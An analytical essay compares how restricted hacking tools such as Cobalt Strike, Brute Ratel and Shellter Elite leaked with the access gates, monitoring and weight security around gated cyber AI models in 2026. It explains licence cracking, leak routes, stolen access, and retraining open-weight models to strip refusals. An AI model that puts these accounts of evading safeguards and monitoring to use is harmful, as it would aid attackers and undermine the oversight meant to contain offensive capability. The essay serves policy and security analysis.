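# What the leak history of restricted hacking tools predicts for gated AI models

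## What restricted hacking tools and gated AI models are

A restricted offensive tool is hacking software, or an exploit, that its maker sells or issues only to approved users. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make a system do what its owner did not allow. Security firms, spyware companies and intelligence agencies have produced such tools for decades, and have tried to keep them from criminals and rival states with customer checks, contracts, export licences and secrecy. Many of the tools got out anyway. In 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI placed similar restrictions on some of their products, because their strongest models can find and exploit software flaws well enough to help an attacker as much as a defender. People disagree about what the history of restricted tools predicts for these products, and much of the disagreement is about what an approved user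 actually possesses.

### Three kinds of restricted tool

Attack-simulation software is a commercial product that imitates what an intruder does once inside a network. Companies hire testers, or keep a "red team" of their own, to break into their networks with permission and report the weak points. The vendor checks who the buyer is before selling, and export rules make it harder to sell to some buyers abroad. An approved buyer receives the whole program, which requires a licence key but runs on the buyer's own computers and hardly needs the vendor except for updates. A cracked copy, with the licence check removed so that anyone can run it, therefore works about as well as a paid one. Criminals have used cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, the best-known program of this kind, for years.

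Spyware for governments is a narrower trade. Vendors such as NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the phone spyware Pegasus, say they sell only to state bodies, chiefly police and intelligence services. The customer gets a console, where an officer picks a phone to infect. If the infection succeeds, the console shows the phone's messages, location and other contents. The expensive part is the exploit that gets the spyware onto the phone. It is often a zero-day, meaning that it uses a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. Vendors differ in how much of the system they install at the customer's site and how much they run themselves, but the officer never needs to handle the exploit's code. The spyware itself runs on the target's phone, where an investigator may find it.

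State agencies also hold exploits of their own. They write some and buy others from private companies. Agency staff, contractors with a security clearance and sometimes an allied service may use them. These users work directly with the files of exploit code and the programs that launch them, on the agency's machines. Secrecy is the only protection, because the tools have no licence check and a zero-day loses most of its value once the software's maker learns of the flaw and repairs it.

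All three depend on files that can be copied, but they differ in who has those files. The attack-simulation vendor gives its file to every customer. The spyware vendor can hold back the most valuable part. The agency gives nothing to outsiders and relies on its own security. A gated AI model most resembles the spyware arrangement, but its developer holds back much more.

### A model on someone else's server

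A gated model is an AI model, or a less restricted setting of one, that its maker offers only to vetted users. They get hosted access, meaning the model stays on the servers of the provider or a partner cloud company. When a user signs in and sends a request, the provider's system checks the account, may screen the request for signs of misuse, and returns an answer. If the user runs the model as an agent, software on the user's machine carries out the model's commands, but the model still runs elsewhere. The user never receives the weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the model. Anyone who has that file can run the model without the provider.

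So three different things can leak: access, weights and outputs.

Access leaks when somebody outside the approved group can send requests, for example through a customer's login. Mythos Preview, Anthropic's first gated cyber model, had an incident of this sort in 2026. The outsider can do whatever the account allows for as long as the account works. The provider may notice, and it can revoke a user's access after granting it. On June 12, 2026, the White House directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then its two newest models. Anthropic responded by pausing both for every user, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). A vendor of installed software cannot disable copies whose licence check has been removed in this way.

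Weights leak when somebody copies the file. The new holder has no account to lose and no provider monitoring their use, so a stolen set of weights is the nearest thing in AI to a cracked copy of a hacking tool. It is harder to use, though, because a model of this size needs a lot of specialised hardware, which a state or a large company can get but a lone criminal usually cannot.

A model's outputs leak when they spread beyond the customer who asked for them. Some outputs are restricted tools in the traditional sense, because a customer who asks for a working exploit receives a file that can leak like any other. Lists of software flaws are nearly as sensitive until the flaws are fixed, and these lists have grown long. Partners in Anthropic's first access programme found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its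 Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report. Of these and a further 5,500 from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, more than 33,000 have so far been rated high or critical. Outputs can also transfer some of the model's abilities to another model trained on them, a process called distillation. A rival needs only a large number of answers to attempt it.

Some customers receive only a gated model's outputs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that the company's code-scanning product, Claude Security, can run on a Mythos model. Claude Security's users get a list of vulnerabilities and suggested patches. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* sets out a scheme that lets approved partners build the company's cyber models into security products and managed services. Many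 more people therefore benefit from a gated model than can prompt it directly.

### The gates in December 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, to use Claude Mythos Preview for defence. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, and had no plan to release the model generally, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Organisations spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and by early June the programme had opened to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. A second programme gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on Anthropic's less capable Opus and Sonnet models.

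On October 6, Anthropic merged the two into an expanded Cyber Verification Program. It said it did this because its public models block most cyber work and defenders need the blocked abilities too (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The program has three tiers, all of which have included Claude Mythos 5.2 since its release in November. OpenAI runs a similar program, Daybreak, which has two tiers and requires an extra approval for its newest cyber model.

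| Tier | Who may apply | What the work is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised break-in tests, development of exploits and attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each; the US government takes part in the review | Tests of power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
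| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security tests and vulnerability research |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with a separate approval | Finding and validating exploitable flaws with the newest cyber model |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires more evidence for higher tiers of access. An individual applying for Defense Access presents a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while a company gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic aims to decide these cases in two days, which probably leaves time for little more than checking identity documents and company registrations. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access needs evidence of professional standing, such as an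 accreditation or a recent public credit for reporting a flaw. It must also attest that it runs background checks, controls the devices its testers use and limits their outbound network traffic.

Anthropic relies on the customer to attest to much of this, though its systems enforce some of the rules directly. The developer console counts the people with access, and if an organisation goes over its limit, all its workspaces lose the programme until the number comes down. The systems can also enforce the rules on API keys, which are strings of characters that let a program use an account and work for whoever holds them. In the console, Defense Access accepts only keys that expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it will accept none. The two higher tiers already require administrators to turn API keys off. From the same date, Defense customers must also have a login method that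 resists phishing.

Approval covers a customer's own security work by default. To serve clients, a firm needs separate approval for each service. In a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model, and the client sees only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let a firm's customers send requests to the model themselves. It bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, and may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees policy violations.

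To see such activity, a provider needs a record of what users do, and the Mythos rules on such records have changed most. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos use for 30 days for safety monitoring, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. It then deletes the data automatically unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it, according to its privacy guidance. Anthropic relaxed this requirement for the previous version after corporate customers complained, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The planned replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, will run automated monitoring on records that stay in the customer's own infrastructure. Until it is ready, eligible members of the programme that already had an exemption from retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic therefore has no 30-day store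 of those customers' requests to search if something later looks wrong. The exemption is reasonable for a bank to want, but it weakens one of the main advantages a hosted model has over an installed program.

OpenAI's arrangement took its present form on August 10, when the company introduced Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red along with a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company controls access through identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on approved use and legal attestations. It also announced that individual members would need a hardware security key, a small physical device used to log in. Existing individual members had until October 1 to comply. While the stricter account security is on, members cannot log in with passwords or with codes sent by email or text. Members may not resell,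 proxy or share their access, and the looser safeguards stay off until an administrator enables them and the user selects them.

Since August OpenAI has tightened access to its top tier. On November 5 the company announced GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reported that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first, because of fears about what it could do in the wrong hands. Approved organisations can connect through the API only from network addresses on an agreed list. Daybreak Blue now offers less than it did in August, when it gave members GPT-5.6 Sol, then a leading general model, without the outer filters. Blue members now get the same standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as everyone else, and need Red approval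 for anything looser. Individuals can no longer apply for Red, although a few have it as an exception.

### What the gate separates

OpenAI has measured what it withholds by gating its cyber models. Its internal test counts how often each model completes requests for advanced offensive work, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login check. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the requests, the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and the standard model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5%. The test measures how often a model goes along with a request and gives little information about how good the resulting work is.

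In that test, Sol's rate rose only from 1.5% to 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, which removes the filters around the model. A provider can restrict a model with separate software that screens requests and answers, or by training the model to refuse, which builds the restriction into its weights. Because removing the filters changed so little, nearly all of Sol's refusals of these particular requests must come from its weights. OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber by training Sol further, partly to reduce refusals and partly to improve its skill at certain tasks. The gain in skill was uneven. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on one test of turning known flaws into working exploits, but Sol did best on a harder one at the standard length. OpenAI also found that Sol was better at finding flaws and writing them up, which it attributed to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports.

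Anthropic's public model, Claude Fable 5.2, and its gated one, Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which Anthropic published when it released both on November 9. They differ in which requests reach that model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and when these flag a request, a less capable model answers it instead. For cyber requests in most Claude applications, the less capable model is Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic used the same design for its first public and gated pair in June, when the diverted requests also included attempts at distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Fable and Mythos users pay the same price per word.

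Because Fable and Mythos share weights, anyone who stole the public model's weights would also get the gated capability. Anthropic runs the filters as a service around the model, so a copied file would not include them. The number of vetted Mythos users therefore doesn't indicate Anthropic's risk of weight theft, since the same weights also serve the general public through Fable, which is available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Someone who got past Fable's filters could also use the gated capability without any approved customer being involved.

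The same holds for OpenAI, with a complication. A thief who took Sol would not have GPT-5.6-Cyber, and Sol refuses almost all of the requests in OpenAI's test. But further training removes refusals, as OpenAI showed, and researchers have done the same to openly released models many times. Scores on the skill tests suggest that Sol already has most of the ability.

A company's less advanced models can also have this capability. With its safeguards off, Claude Opus 5.5, a public model one step below Fable, scored 67.6% on a set of simulated attack scenarios run by Anthropic. Mythos 5.1, the gated model of the previous generation, scored 61.7%, and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, in the results Anthropic published with that model. A thief would not need the newest weights to get capabilities that Anthropic had recently reserved for vetted users.

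The gate, in short, controls who may ask. Hacking tools and gated models can escape that control by the same five leak routes, a leak route being the way a restricted capability reaches people not approved to have it:

- A customer passes on a copy of what the maker supplied.
- An approved user lends or sells access, or somebody steals it.
- An employee or contractor of the maker takes the capability out.
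- An outsider breaks in, at the maker or at anyone else who holds a copy, and takes one.
- Someone on the receiving end captures it through use, as when a target's defenders record an exploit or a rival company trains a model on the answers.

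## Three forecasts drawn from the same record

People who work on security make three different forecasts about gated AI models. The leak forecast is that the models will get out as the hacking tools did. The head-start forecast is that the gates will hold long enough to give defenders a useful period with a capability before attackers get it, because a hosted model is not a program stored on a customer's disk. The catch-up forecast is that leaks will matter little because rival models will soon offer the same ability anyway. Several people hold parts of more than one forecast.

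### Every added user is another chance of a leak

In April 2026 a handful of people in a private Discord chat reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software-security firm Contrast Security, said "It was bound to happen" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic had given access to only about 40 companies, but Lindner thought that thousands of people inside them probably had it, and that each additional person made a leak more likely.

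If each user has an independent chance *p* of letting the capability out in a year, the chance that at least one of *n* users does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an illustrative *p* of one in a thousand, the leak risk is just under 10% for a hundred users, 63% for a thousand and 95% for three thousand. Better vetting lowers *p*, but a programme that grows tenfold has to cut *p* by roughly a factor of ten to keep its risk the same. Anthropic's first programme grew from about fifty organisations to more than 200 in two months, and OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding its own to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

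Lindner also drew a conclusion about states. If a random online forum could get in, he argued, then China already had.

Hamza Chaudhry, who leads work on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group focused on large-scale AI risks, has written more about the weights than about the users. In *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (2026), Nolan reported that he sees a "governance gap" because AI systems are entering offensive cyber operations faster than policymakers can write rules for using and securing them. Nolan herself supplied the historical precedent, in which a group called the Shadow Brokers published tools widely attributed to the US National Security Agency (NSA).

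Chaudhry makes his fuller case in a paper on protecting weights in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, he writes, and stealing one costs orders of magnitude less, so the weights are an unusually attractive target. He cites a study by the research organisation RAND that identified 38 distinct ways to attack them, such as an employee copying them to a drive or an intruder breaching the company's cloud provider. Chaudhry wrote the paper for a roundtable in July 2025, where participants worried that many AI companies still ran their security more like a start-up or a university department and might not notice a theft. He does not treat theft as inevitable, and recommends, among other things, that a second person approve any export of weights and that hardware keep them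 encrypted in memory.

The most direct appeal to history comes from a commentary in the defence and strategy publication War on the Rocks. Its writer concedes that Anthropic's programme is a gate for now but adds that "gates have not kept nation-state-grade capabilities contained for long". The NSA built its tools in classified compartments, where staff were at least nominally accountable, but the tools still leaked. Attackers used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, which did some ten billion dollars of damage. Mythos came out of a commercial product plan, and Anthropic accidentally exposed material about it in a public data store before the announcement. The writer argues that if an intelligence agency could not contain its tools, a company with customers to serve has little chance of containing its model.

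Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt support gating but accept part of this. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), they warn that reserving a model for selected defenders creates a high-value target. The model's security then depends on the developer, its contractors and every partner organisation.

### A hosted model leaves nothing to crack

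Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) made the main argument for the head-start forecast four years before Mythos, using OpenAI's early language model GPT-3 as its example. Shevlane pointed out that software is both information, in a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that does something when it runs. A developer who gives out the file gives out both, but one who keeps it on a server can let people use the tool, within limits, without giving them the file.

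Shevlane thought that developers could not solve the problem by releasing only some of the information. Microsoft researchers once tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies they considered often offensive. They published the model but withheld the last piece of code needed to make it produce text. Users could either do nothing with the model or find substitute code online and use it for anything. No amount of information would enable only the good uses. He added that developers cannot take back information they have shared, and that recipients can easily pass it on.

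Shevlane divided the controls that hosting makes possible into two sorts. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what, and they include vetting, separate tiers for different users, monitoring and blocking accounts. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from building a version without those rules. Users have no local copy to alter, and a limit on the number of requests makes it harder to train a rival model on the answers. Shevlane also considered the method that sellers of hacking tools mostly rely on, a licence key for software on the customer's own machine. He judged it less secure, and it gives the developer no way to watch what the customer does. His reasoning implies that the tools' record is a poor guide to hosted models, because it is largely a history of developers handing over files.

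OpenAI relies on the same features. In April it said that the risk of a cyber capability depends on the model, the user, the evidence that the user is trustworthy and the level of access. It therefore said it might restrict its more permissive models where it can see little of how they are used, such as when it keeps no record of a customer's data or when requests arrive through another company's platform. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), which OpenAI published the same month, lists what the company can do after launch if the risk rises: block more requests, reduce quotas, make users log in again, move them to a lower tier or remove them. OpenAI also checks past activity against threat intelligence to find hostile users and compromised accounts.

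These controls can differ between accounts. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability on the company's own scale. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company made the model behave more strictly for accounts it considers risky and expanded monitoring of high-risk users. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to talk the model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave the most advanced abilities to a small group of testers first.

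Both companies' statements allow for the gate to fail eventually. OpenAI wrote that cyber-capable AI will "almost certainly" become available worldwide, and that the open question is whether democratic countries can turn a temporary lead into a lasting defensive advantage. In *Claude Project Glasswing*, Anthropic similarly promised defenders a head start, and in August it said its first programme had given them time to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users. The head-start forecast is therefore wrong if attackers get an equivalent model before defenders have had time to do much, but not if they get one later.

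The companies disagreed at first about how many defenders to let in. OpenAI argued in April that limiting such models to very few approved partners, roughly what Anthropic was then doing, misses the point because attackers will not wait. It proposed "controlled acceleration", with stronger vetting and monitoring for stronger capabilities. Anthropic has since found a way to serve more people without letting more people direct the model. It considers direct access the riskiest arrangement, since a malicious user can steer the model toward harm, and considers a product that returns only a patch or an alert much safer. This partly addresses Lindner's concern, which grows with the number of people who have access.

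In their IAPS memo, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt agree that what they call differential access can buy defenders time, but they think the companies focus too much on access and too little on getting the models to work in defenders' systems. Hospitals and utilities run around the clock and cannot install every patch, so finding flaws faster may help attackers if the operators cannot respond. Cost is another obstacle, because Mythos cost roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the US government to negotiate access for agencies and infrastructure operators, test automated break-in tools on federal networks, and fund systems that recommend other protections where patching is not feasible.

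### Rivals will have the same ability soon

Wendi Whitmore, chief security intelligence officer at the security company Palo Alto Networks, is sometimes quoted in support of the leak forecast. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Readies Rollout of New Cyber Model as Industry Shifts to Defense* reports that she warned such capabilities will inevitably leak or be replicated. The original report, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), includes only her prediction that a new model with similar capabilities would be out in the wild within weeks or months. That is a forecast about competitors and does not depend on a leak. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, made a similar point to Axios, saying that the ability to find flaws in old code already exists and nobody can stop models from having it.

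Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, made the fullest version of the case after the US government's June order led Anthropic to pause Mythos 5. He begins by agreeing with the companies about hosted models. Attackers who used one had to keep creating fake accounts and coax the model into helping, and the provider's logs could still expose their methods and targets later. Saxe compares this to hiding in a "panopticon", a prison where inmates can always be watched, and believes it discouraged many attackers.

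But Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, has now removed that cost. An attacker can retrain it to refuse nothing and run it privately on eight specialised chips. Saxe expects a criminal market in hosting such models to follow. Keeping defenders away from Mythos therefore denies them a model that its provider monitors closely, while attackers use an unmonitored one. He wants as many defenders as possible to have AI, even if attackers sometimes gain access to the best hosted models as a result. Two weeks after the order, Uren (2026) reached a similar view of the access debate, as the title *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* indicates.

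The security leaders who wrote to the US government that June made a narrower case, objecting to the loss of Fable 5, the public model. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, led the group, and more than 40 people had signed within days, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). They argued that the restrictions had taken the best models from defenders with no real risk to justify it. Stamos thought Fable's ability to write a proof of concept, a demonstration that a flaw is real, had alarmed the White House. Attackers can build on these demonstrations, and defenders need them to understand what to fix. According to the letter, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's lesser models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could also write them.

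Stamos also said that only the two gated Mythos models could turn those demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. Defense One (2026) quoted the signatories as saying that Anthropic had built such aggressive protections against offensive use into Fable that security people joked about them on launch day. The signatories objected to restricting an ability that competitors already sell or give away.

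Bruce Schneier, a security technologist and writer, accepts only part of the catch-up forecast. In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, he sees no reason to think Mythos unique and notes that the security firm AISLE reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. Nolan explains that AISLE made the task easier by giving those models the sections of code that contained the flaws. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told her that smaller models may match Mythos when used by someone with more skill and better tools. AISLE's chief executive, Stanislav Fort, thought a restricted release made more sense if the worry was writing new exploits than if it was finding bugs.

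Schneier nonetheless calls it sensible to give the largest software vendors early access, since they can patch first, but he thinks the group is too narrow. The models perform best on widely used software that resembles their training data, and do worse on medical devices or industrial controls. An attacker who knows those systems well could supply the missing expertise, so Schneier wants access for academics and specialists who could find the flaws first. He also wants public rules instead of one company's judgment.

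### Where the forecasts part

Lindner's reasoning is based on the number of people with access, but the effect of that number depends on whether each person holds a copy of the program or only a login. If no customer has a working copy, adding customers leads to more small leaks that the provider can close, but doesn't raise the chance of one that it can't. This only helps if providers can detect a shared or stolen account and shut it down before it has been used much.

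Chaudhry's worry about theft applies however few customers a model has, and the head-start forecast holds only if the weights stay secure for at least as long as defenders need the lead. The companies and their critics also disagree about whether people can copy a model's abilities by using it. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* attributes part of the speed of Chinese AI companies to distillation from American models. If that is right, these companies are catching up partly through leakage from the models they are chasing.

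The forecasts differ most on timing. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by three to seven months. On those figures, a leak in the first week would erase almost all of the defenders' head start, while a leak in the eighth month would erase little of it. The value of the head start also depends on how quickly harm follows once attackers have the capability, and the Just Security analysis notes that organisations have long taken weeks or months to install patches after vendors release them.

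It is unclear how much the record proves, because leaks bring tools to public attention, while a tool that stayed with its approved users throughout its useful life leaves little evidence. Forecasters who cite the Shadow Brokers are relying on known leaks and have no count of the tools that never got out.

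## Whether approved customers can pass on a working copy

If a program runs without its maker's involvement, a customer can pass on a copy that nobody can recall. The makers of Cobalt Strike, Brute Ratel and Shellter Elite, three commercial tools for authorised break-in tests, checked their buyers, but criminals still got working copies of all three. The makers of Brute Ratel and Shellter Elite knew this had happened to Cobalt Strike.

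### How Cobalt Strike got loose

Cobalt Strike, first sold in 2012, is for security testers who already have access to a client's network. The tester runs a small program called Beacon on one machine, and Beacon takes orders from a server that the tester controls. From one screen, the tester can collect passwords and move on to other machines, while the client learns whether its staff notice. A criminal who has broken into a network wants the same features. Fortra, which now owns Cobalt Strike, writes that the product "aspires to differ little from the advanced threat malware it emulates".

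Fortra therefore tries to control who gets the program. It screens every order and trial request for signs of deception, checks foreign buyers against US lists of prohibited parties, and considers whether each buyer has a plausible use for the program. It reports all export sales to the US government. Fortra also makes the trial version worse at evading defences, and licensed copies put a customer identifier into the files they generate.

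The program's creator, Raphael Mudge, described one case of customer screening in a post on the Cobalt Strike website. A detective in a small-town police department had asked for a trial. The department's identity and location raised no concerns, so an identity check alone would have approved the request, but the company refused because it could not see why so small a force would need the program. A few days later, an oddly written follow-up came from the same address under the sender name "Minolta Copier". The company concluded that an intruder was sending mail through the department's hacked copier, and called the department to warn it.

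Strategic Cyber, Mudge's company, vetted its early customers and charged them high fees, but anyone could download the trial version immediately, without screening. According to Recorded Future's *Out of the Blue* (2019), criminals and state hackers downloaded it and found ways to crack it, and unauthorised copies began to appear on dark-web markets.

A cracked copy stays free because the licence check is code inside the program, running on the customer's own computer. It stops the program if there is no valid licence. Someone with enough skill can alter the file to skip this step, and the rest of the program still works because it doesn't depend on the check. Only one person has to do this once, because every copy of the altered file is also free. The maker can still cancel the original customer's licence, but that doesn't stop the altered copies from working.

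Removing the check also makes it harder for the maker to trace a leak. Since December 2017 each Beacon has carried a number issued by the licence server, and NCC Group notes that this number should be unique to one installation. Someone who has altered the program does not have to keep the real number.

In November 2020, what appeared to be Cobalt Strike's source code turned up on GitHub. SiliconANGLE (2020) noted a dispute over whether it was genuine. Somebody seems to have reconstructed the code from the finished program, repaired the gaps and removed the licence check. Security Affairs' *The alleged decompiled source code of Cobalt Strike toolkit leaked online* reported that other users had already copied the repository hundreds of times. The dispute mattered little to criminals, because they could modify the reconstruction and build a working program from it.

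Two years later Google tried to count the versions of Cobalt Strike in circulation by collecting its program files through VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for dozens of antivirus products to scan. It found 275 different files covering 34 versions, from the product's first year up to version 4.7. Help Net Security's *Google seeks to make Cobalt Strike useless to attackers* describes the 34 as every cracked version the team could find. SecurityWeek's *Google Making Cobalt Strike Pentesting Tool Harder to Abuse* quotes Google's phrase "34 different Cobalt Strike release versions", which leaves open whether all of the files were cracked. Either way, we can't work out from the number of versions how many customers leaked a copy.

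Google also said the unauthorised copies were as powerful as the paid product, but they were typically at least one version behind and could not easily be upgraded without an active licence. Google therefore wrote its detection rules only for old versions, to avoid disrupting paying customers on the current one. A maker that keeps improving its product can still limit unauthorised users to older versions.

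Criminals still used Cobalt Strike heavily. *Cobalt Strike* (2021), by the email security company Proofpoint, reported that attackers' use of the program rose 161% from 2019 to 2020, and that they had already targeted tens of thousands of organisations with it. Proofpoint could attribute two-thirds of the campaigns from 2016 to 2018 to well-resourced criminal organisations or state-backed groups, but only 15% of those from 2019 to mid-2021 to any group it knew. The most likely explanation is that the program had spread from a few capable groups to many less capable ones.

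These figures have limits. According to CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals are deploying legit security tools far more than before, researchers conclude*, Proofpoint declined to give the numbers behind the percentage. Attackers had also begun to send Beacon directly by email, which made it easier for an email-security company to see. Proofpoint points out that groups are harder to tell apart when everyone uses the same tool. This would lower the share it could attribute even if the same groups were at work.

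The use was also widespread by other measures. The security company Cisco Talos found Cobalt Strike in 66% of ransomware attacks in the last quarter of 2020, according to Recorded Future (2021). Recorded Future also found unaltered Cobalt Strike on 13.5% of the control servers it identified in 2020, although some of those probably belonged to legitimate testers. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) linked ransomware associated with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Microsoft and Fortra had by then obtained a court order against the cracked copies. Fortra later reported that the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80% over two years, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*.

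### Brute Ratel and the buyers who passed the checks

Chetan Nayak, who had worked for the security firms Mandiant and CrowdStrike, released Brute Ratel in December 2020. It does much the same work as Cobalt Strike, but Nayak designed it specifically to evade companies' security software. By May 2022 he had 480 users at 350 customers, and he charged $2,500 a user.

Nayak also vetted his buyers by looking into their business and work history and requiring an official business email address and domain, according to CIS's *Brute Ratel*. He took payment only by bank transfer, to be surer where the money came from, and warned that he could cancel the licence of anyone who misused the product.

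On May 19, 2022, somebody uploaded to VirusTotal a file that posed as a job applicant's CV, and all 56 security vendors that evaluated it judged it harmless. Unit 42, the threat-research team of Palo Alto Networks, found that opening the file would install Brute Ratel. The team then traced a second sample to a server with connections to several suspected victims, including an organisation in Argentina and a large textile manufacturer in Mexico. Unit 42 thought an authorised test highly unlikely because the victims were so scattered and an administrator was apparently connecting from a home address in Ukraine. The CV file was packaged much like those of APT29, a group linked to Russian intelligence, but Unit 42's *When Pentest Tools Go Brutal* says that packaging alone is not enough to attribute it.

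People still disagree about how the attackers got their licences. Nayak first replied that they were not ransomware gangs, that a non-disclosure agreement kept him from saying much, and that he had revoked their licences, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Threat actors exchange beacons for badgers to evade endpoint security*. According to SC Media's *Novel threat simulation tool increasingly exploited by hackers*, he also blamed an aggrieved employee for leaking the licence. SOCRadar adds that the employee worked for one of his customers.

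Vitali Kremez, chief executive of the threat-intelligence firm AdvIntel, gave a different account, saying that former members of the ransomware gang Conti were setting up fake American companies to buy licences. Both men may be right, since Nayak was describing the attack that Unit 42 found and Kremez was describing a wider practice. In July 2022 the security company Sophos found Brute Ratel in an attack by the ransomware group BlackCat, so at least one gang did have it.

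The two explanations describe different failures. Better vetting of companies would help stop a fake company from buying the tool. It would do very little to stop an aggrieved employee of a genuine customer from leaking it, because the maker never assessed that person.

Up to this point, Nayak could revoke a licence when he learned that someone was misusing it. On September 13, 2022, an archive containing a valid copy of Brute Ratel 1.2.2 appeared on VirusTotal, where security researchers can download files. Nayak accused MDSec, a British testing firm with a competing product, of leaking it. Will Thomas, a researcher who blogs as BushidoToken, called the accusation unfounded and disproven in *Brute Ratel cracked and shared across the Cybercriminal Underground* (2022), and wrote that nobody knew who had uploaded the file. Sophos later placed the uploader in Ukraine. According to Nayak, a Russian-speaking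 group called Molecules removed the licence check after the upload.

The cracked version circulated in private Telegram groups before it reached the main Russian- and English-language crime forums. Thomas explains in *Cracked Brute Ratel C4 framework proliferates across the cybercriminal underground* that anybody could now use it without Nayak's consent. He expected its criminal use to grow, as Cobalt Strike's had after the GitHub leak.

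The leaked copy of Brute Ratel didn't spread widely among criminals, at least at first. Between September 2022 and March 2023, Sophos saw fewer than 20 separate detections of Brute Ratel among its customers, excluding tests, compared with thousands of Cobalt Strike. Sean Gallagher of Sophos offers several explanations. Publication on VirusTotal gave defenders the program too, so security companies quickly learned to recognise it. Nayak's later changes seem to have made newer versions harder to crack, which left them to people who could hide a purchase behind a front company. Some criminals disliked the interface. They could also already get Cobalt Strike free, so the leaked Brute Ratel offered most of them little.

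Attackers still used Brute Ratel, however. Gallagher's *The Phantom Menace* mentions a spying campaign, allegedly connected to Russian intelligence, that used it alongside Cobalt Strike. The DFIR Report's *From a Single Click* (2025) reconstructs an intrusion lasting nearly two months in which both tools also appeared. Brute Ratel's case shows that a cracked copy doesn't always become a mass weapon, but Nayak's vetting deserves little of the credit. Defenders' quick access to the same file probably did more to prevent that.

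### One copy of Shellter Elite

Shellter is a program that testers use to wrap their other tools so that antivirus software does not recognise them. Its maker, the Shellter Project, limits sales by country, investigates prospective buyers, and requires them to sign a licence agreement. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Use Leaked Shellter Tool* (2025), the company said this process had prevented any leak from the launch of its Pro Plus edition in February 2023 until the spring of 2025. Two years without a leak is a better record than Cobalt Strike's, so the vetting was not useless, but a single failure was enough to let hackers get the tool.

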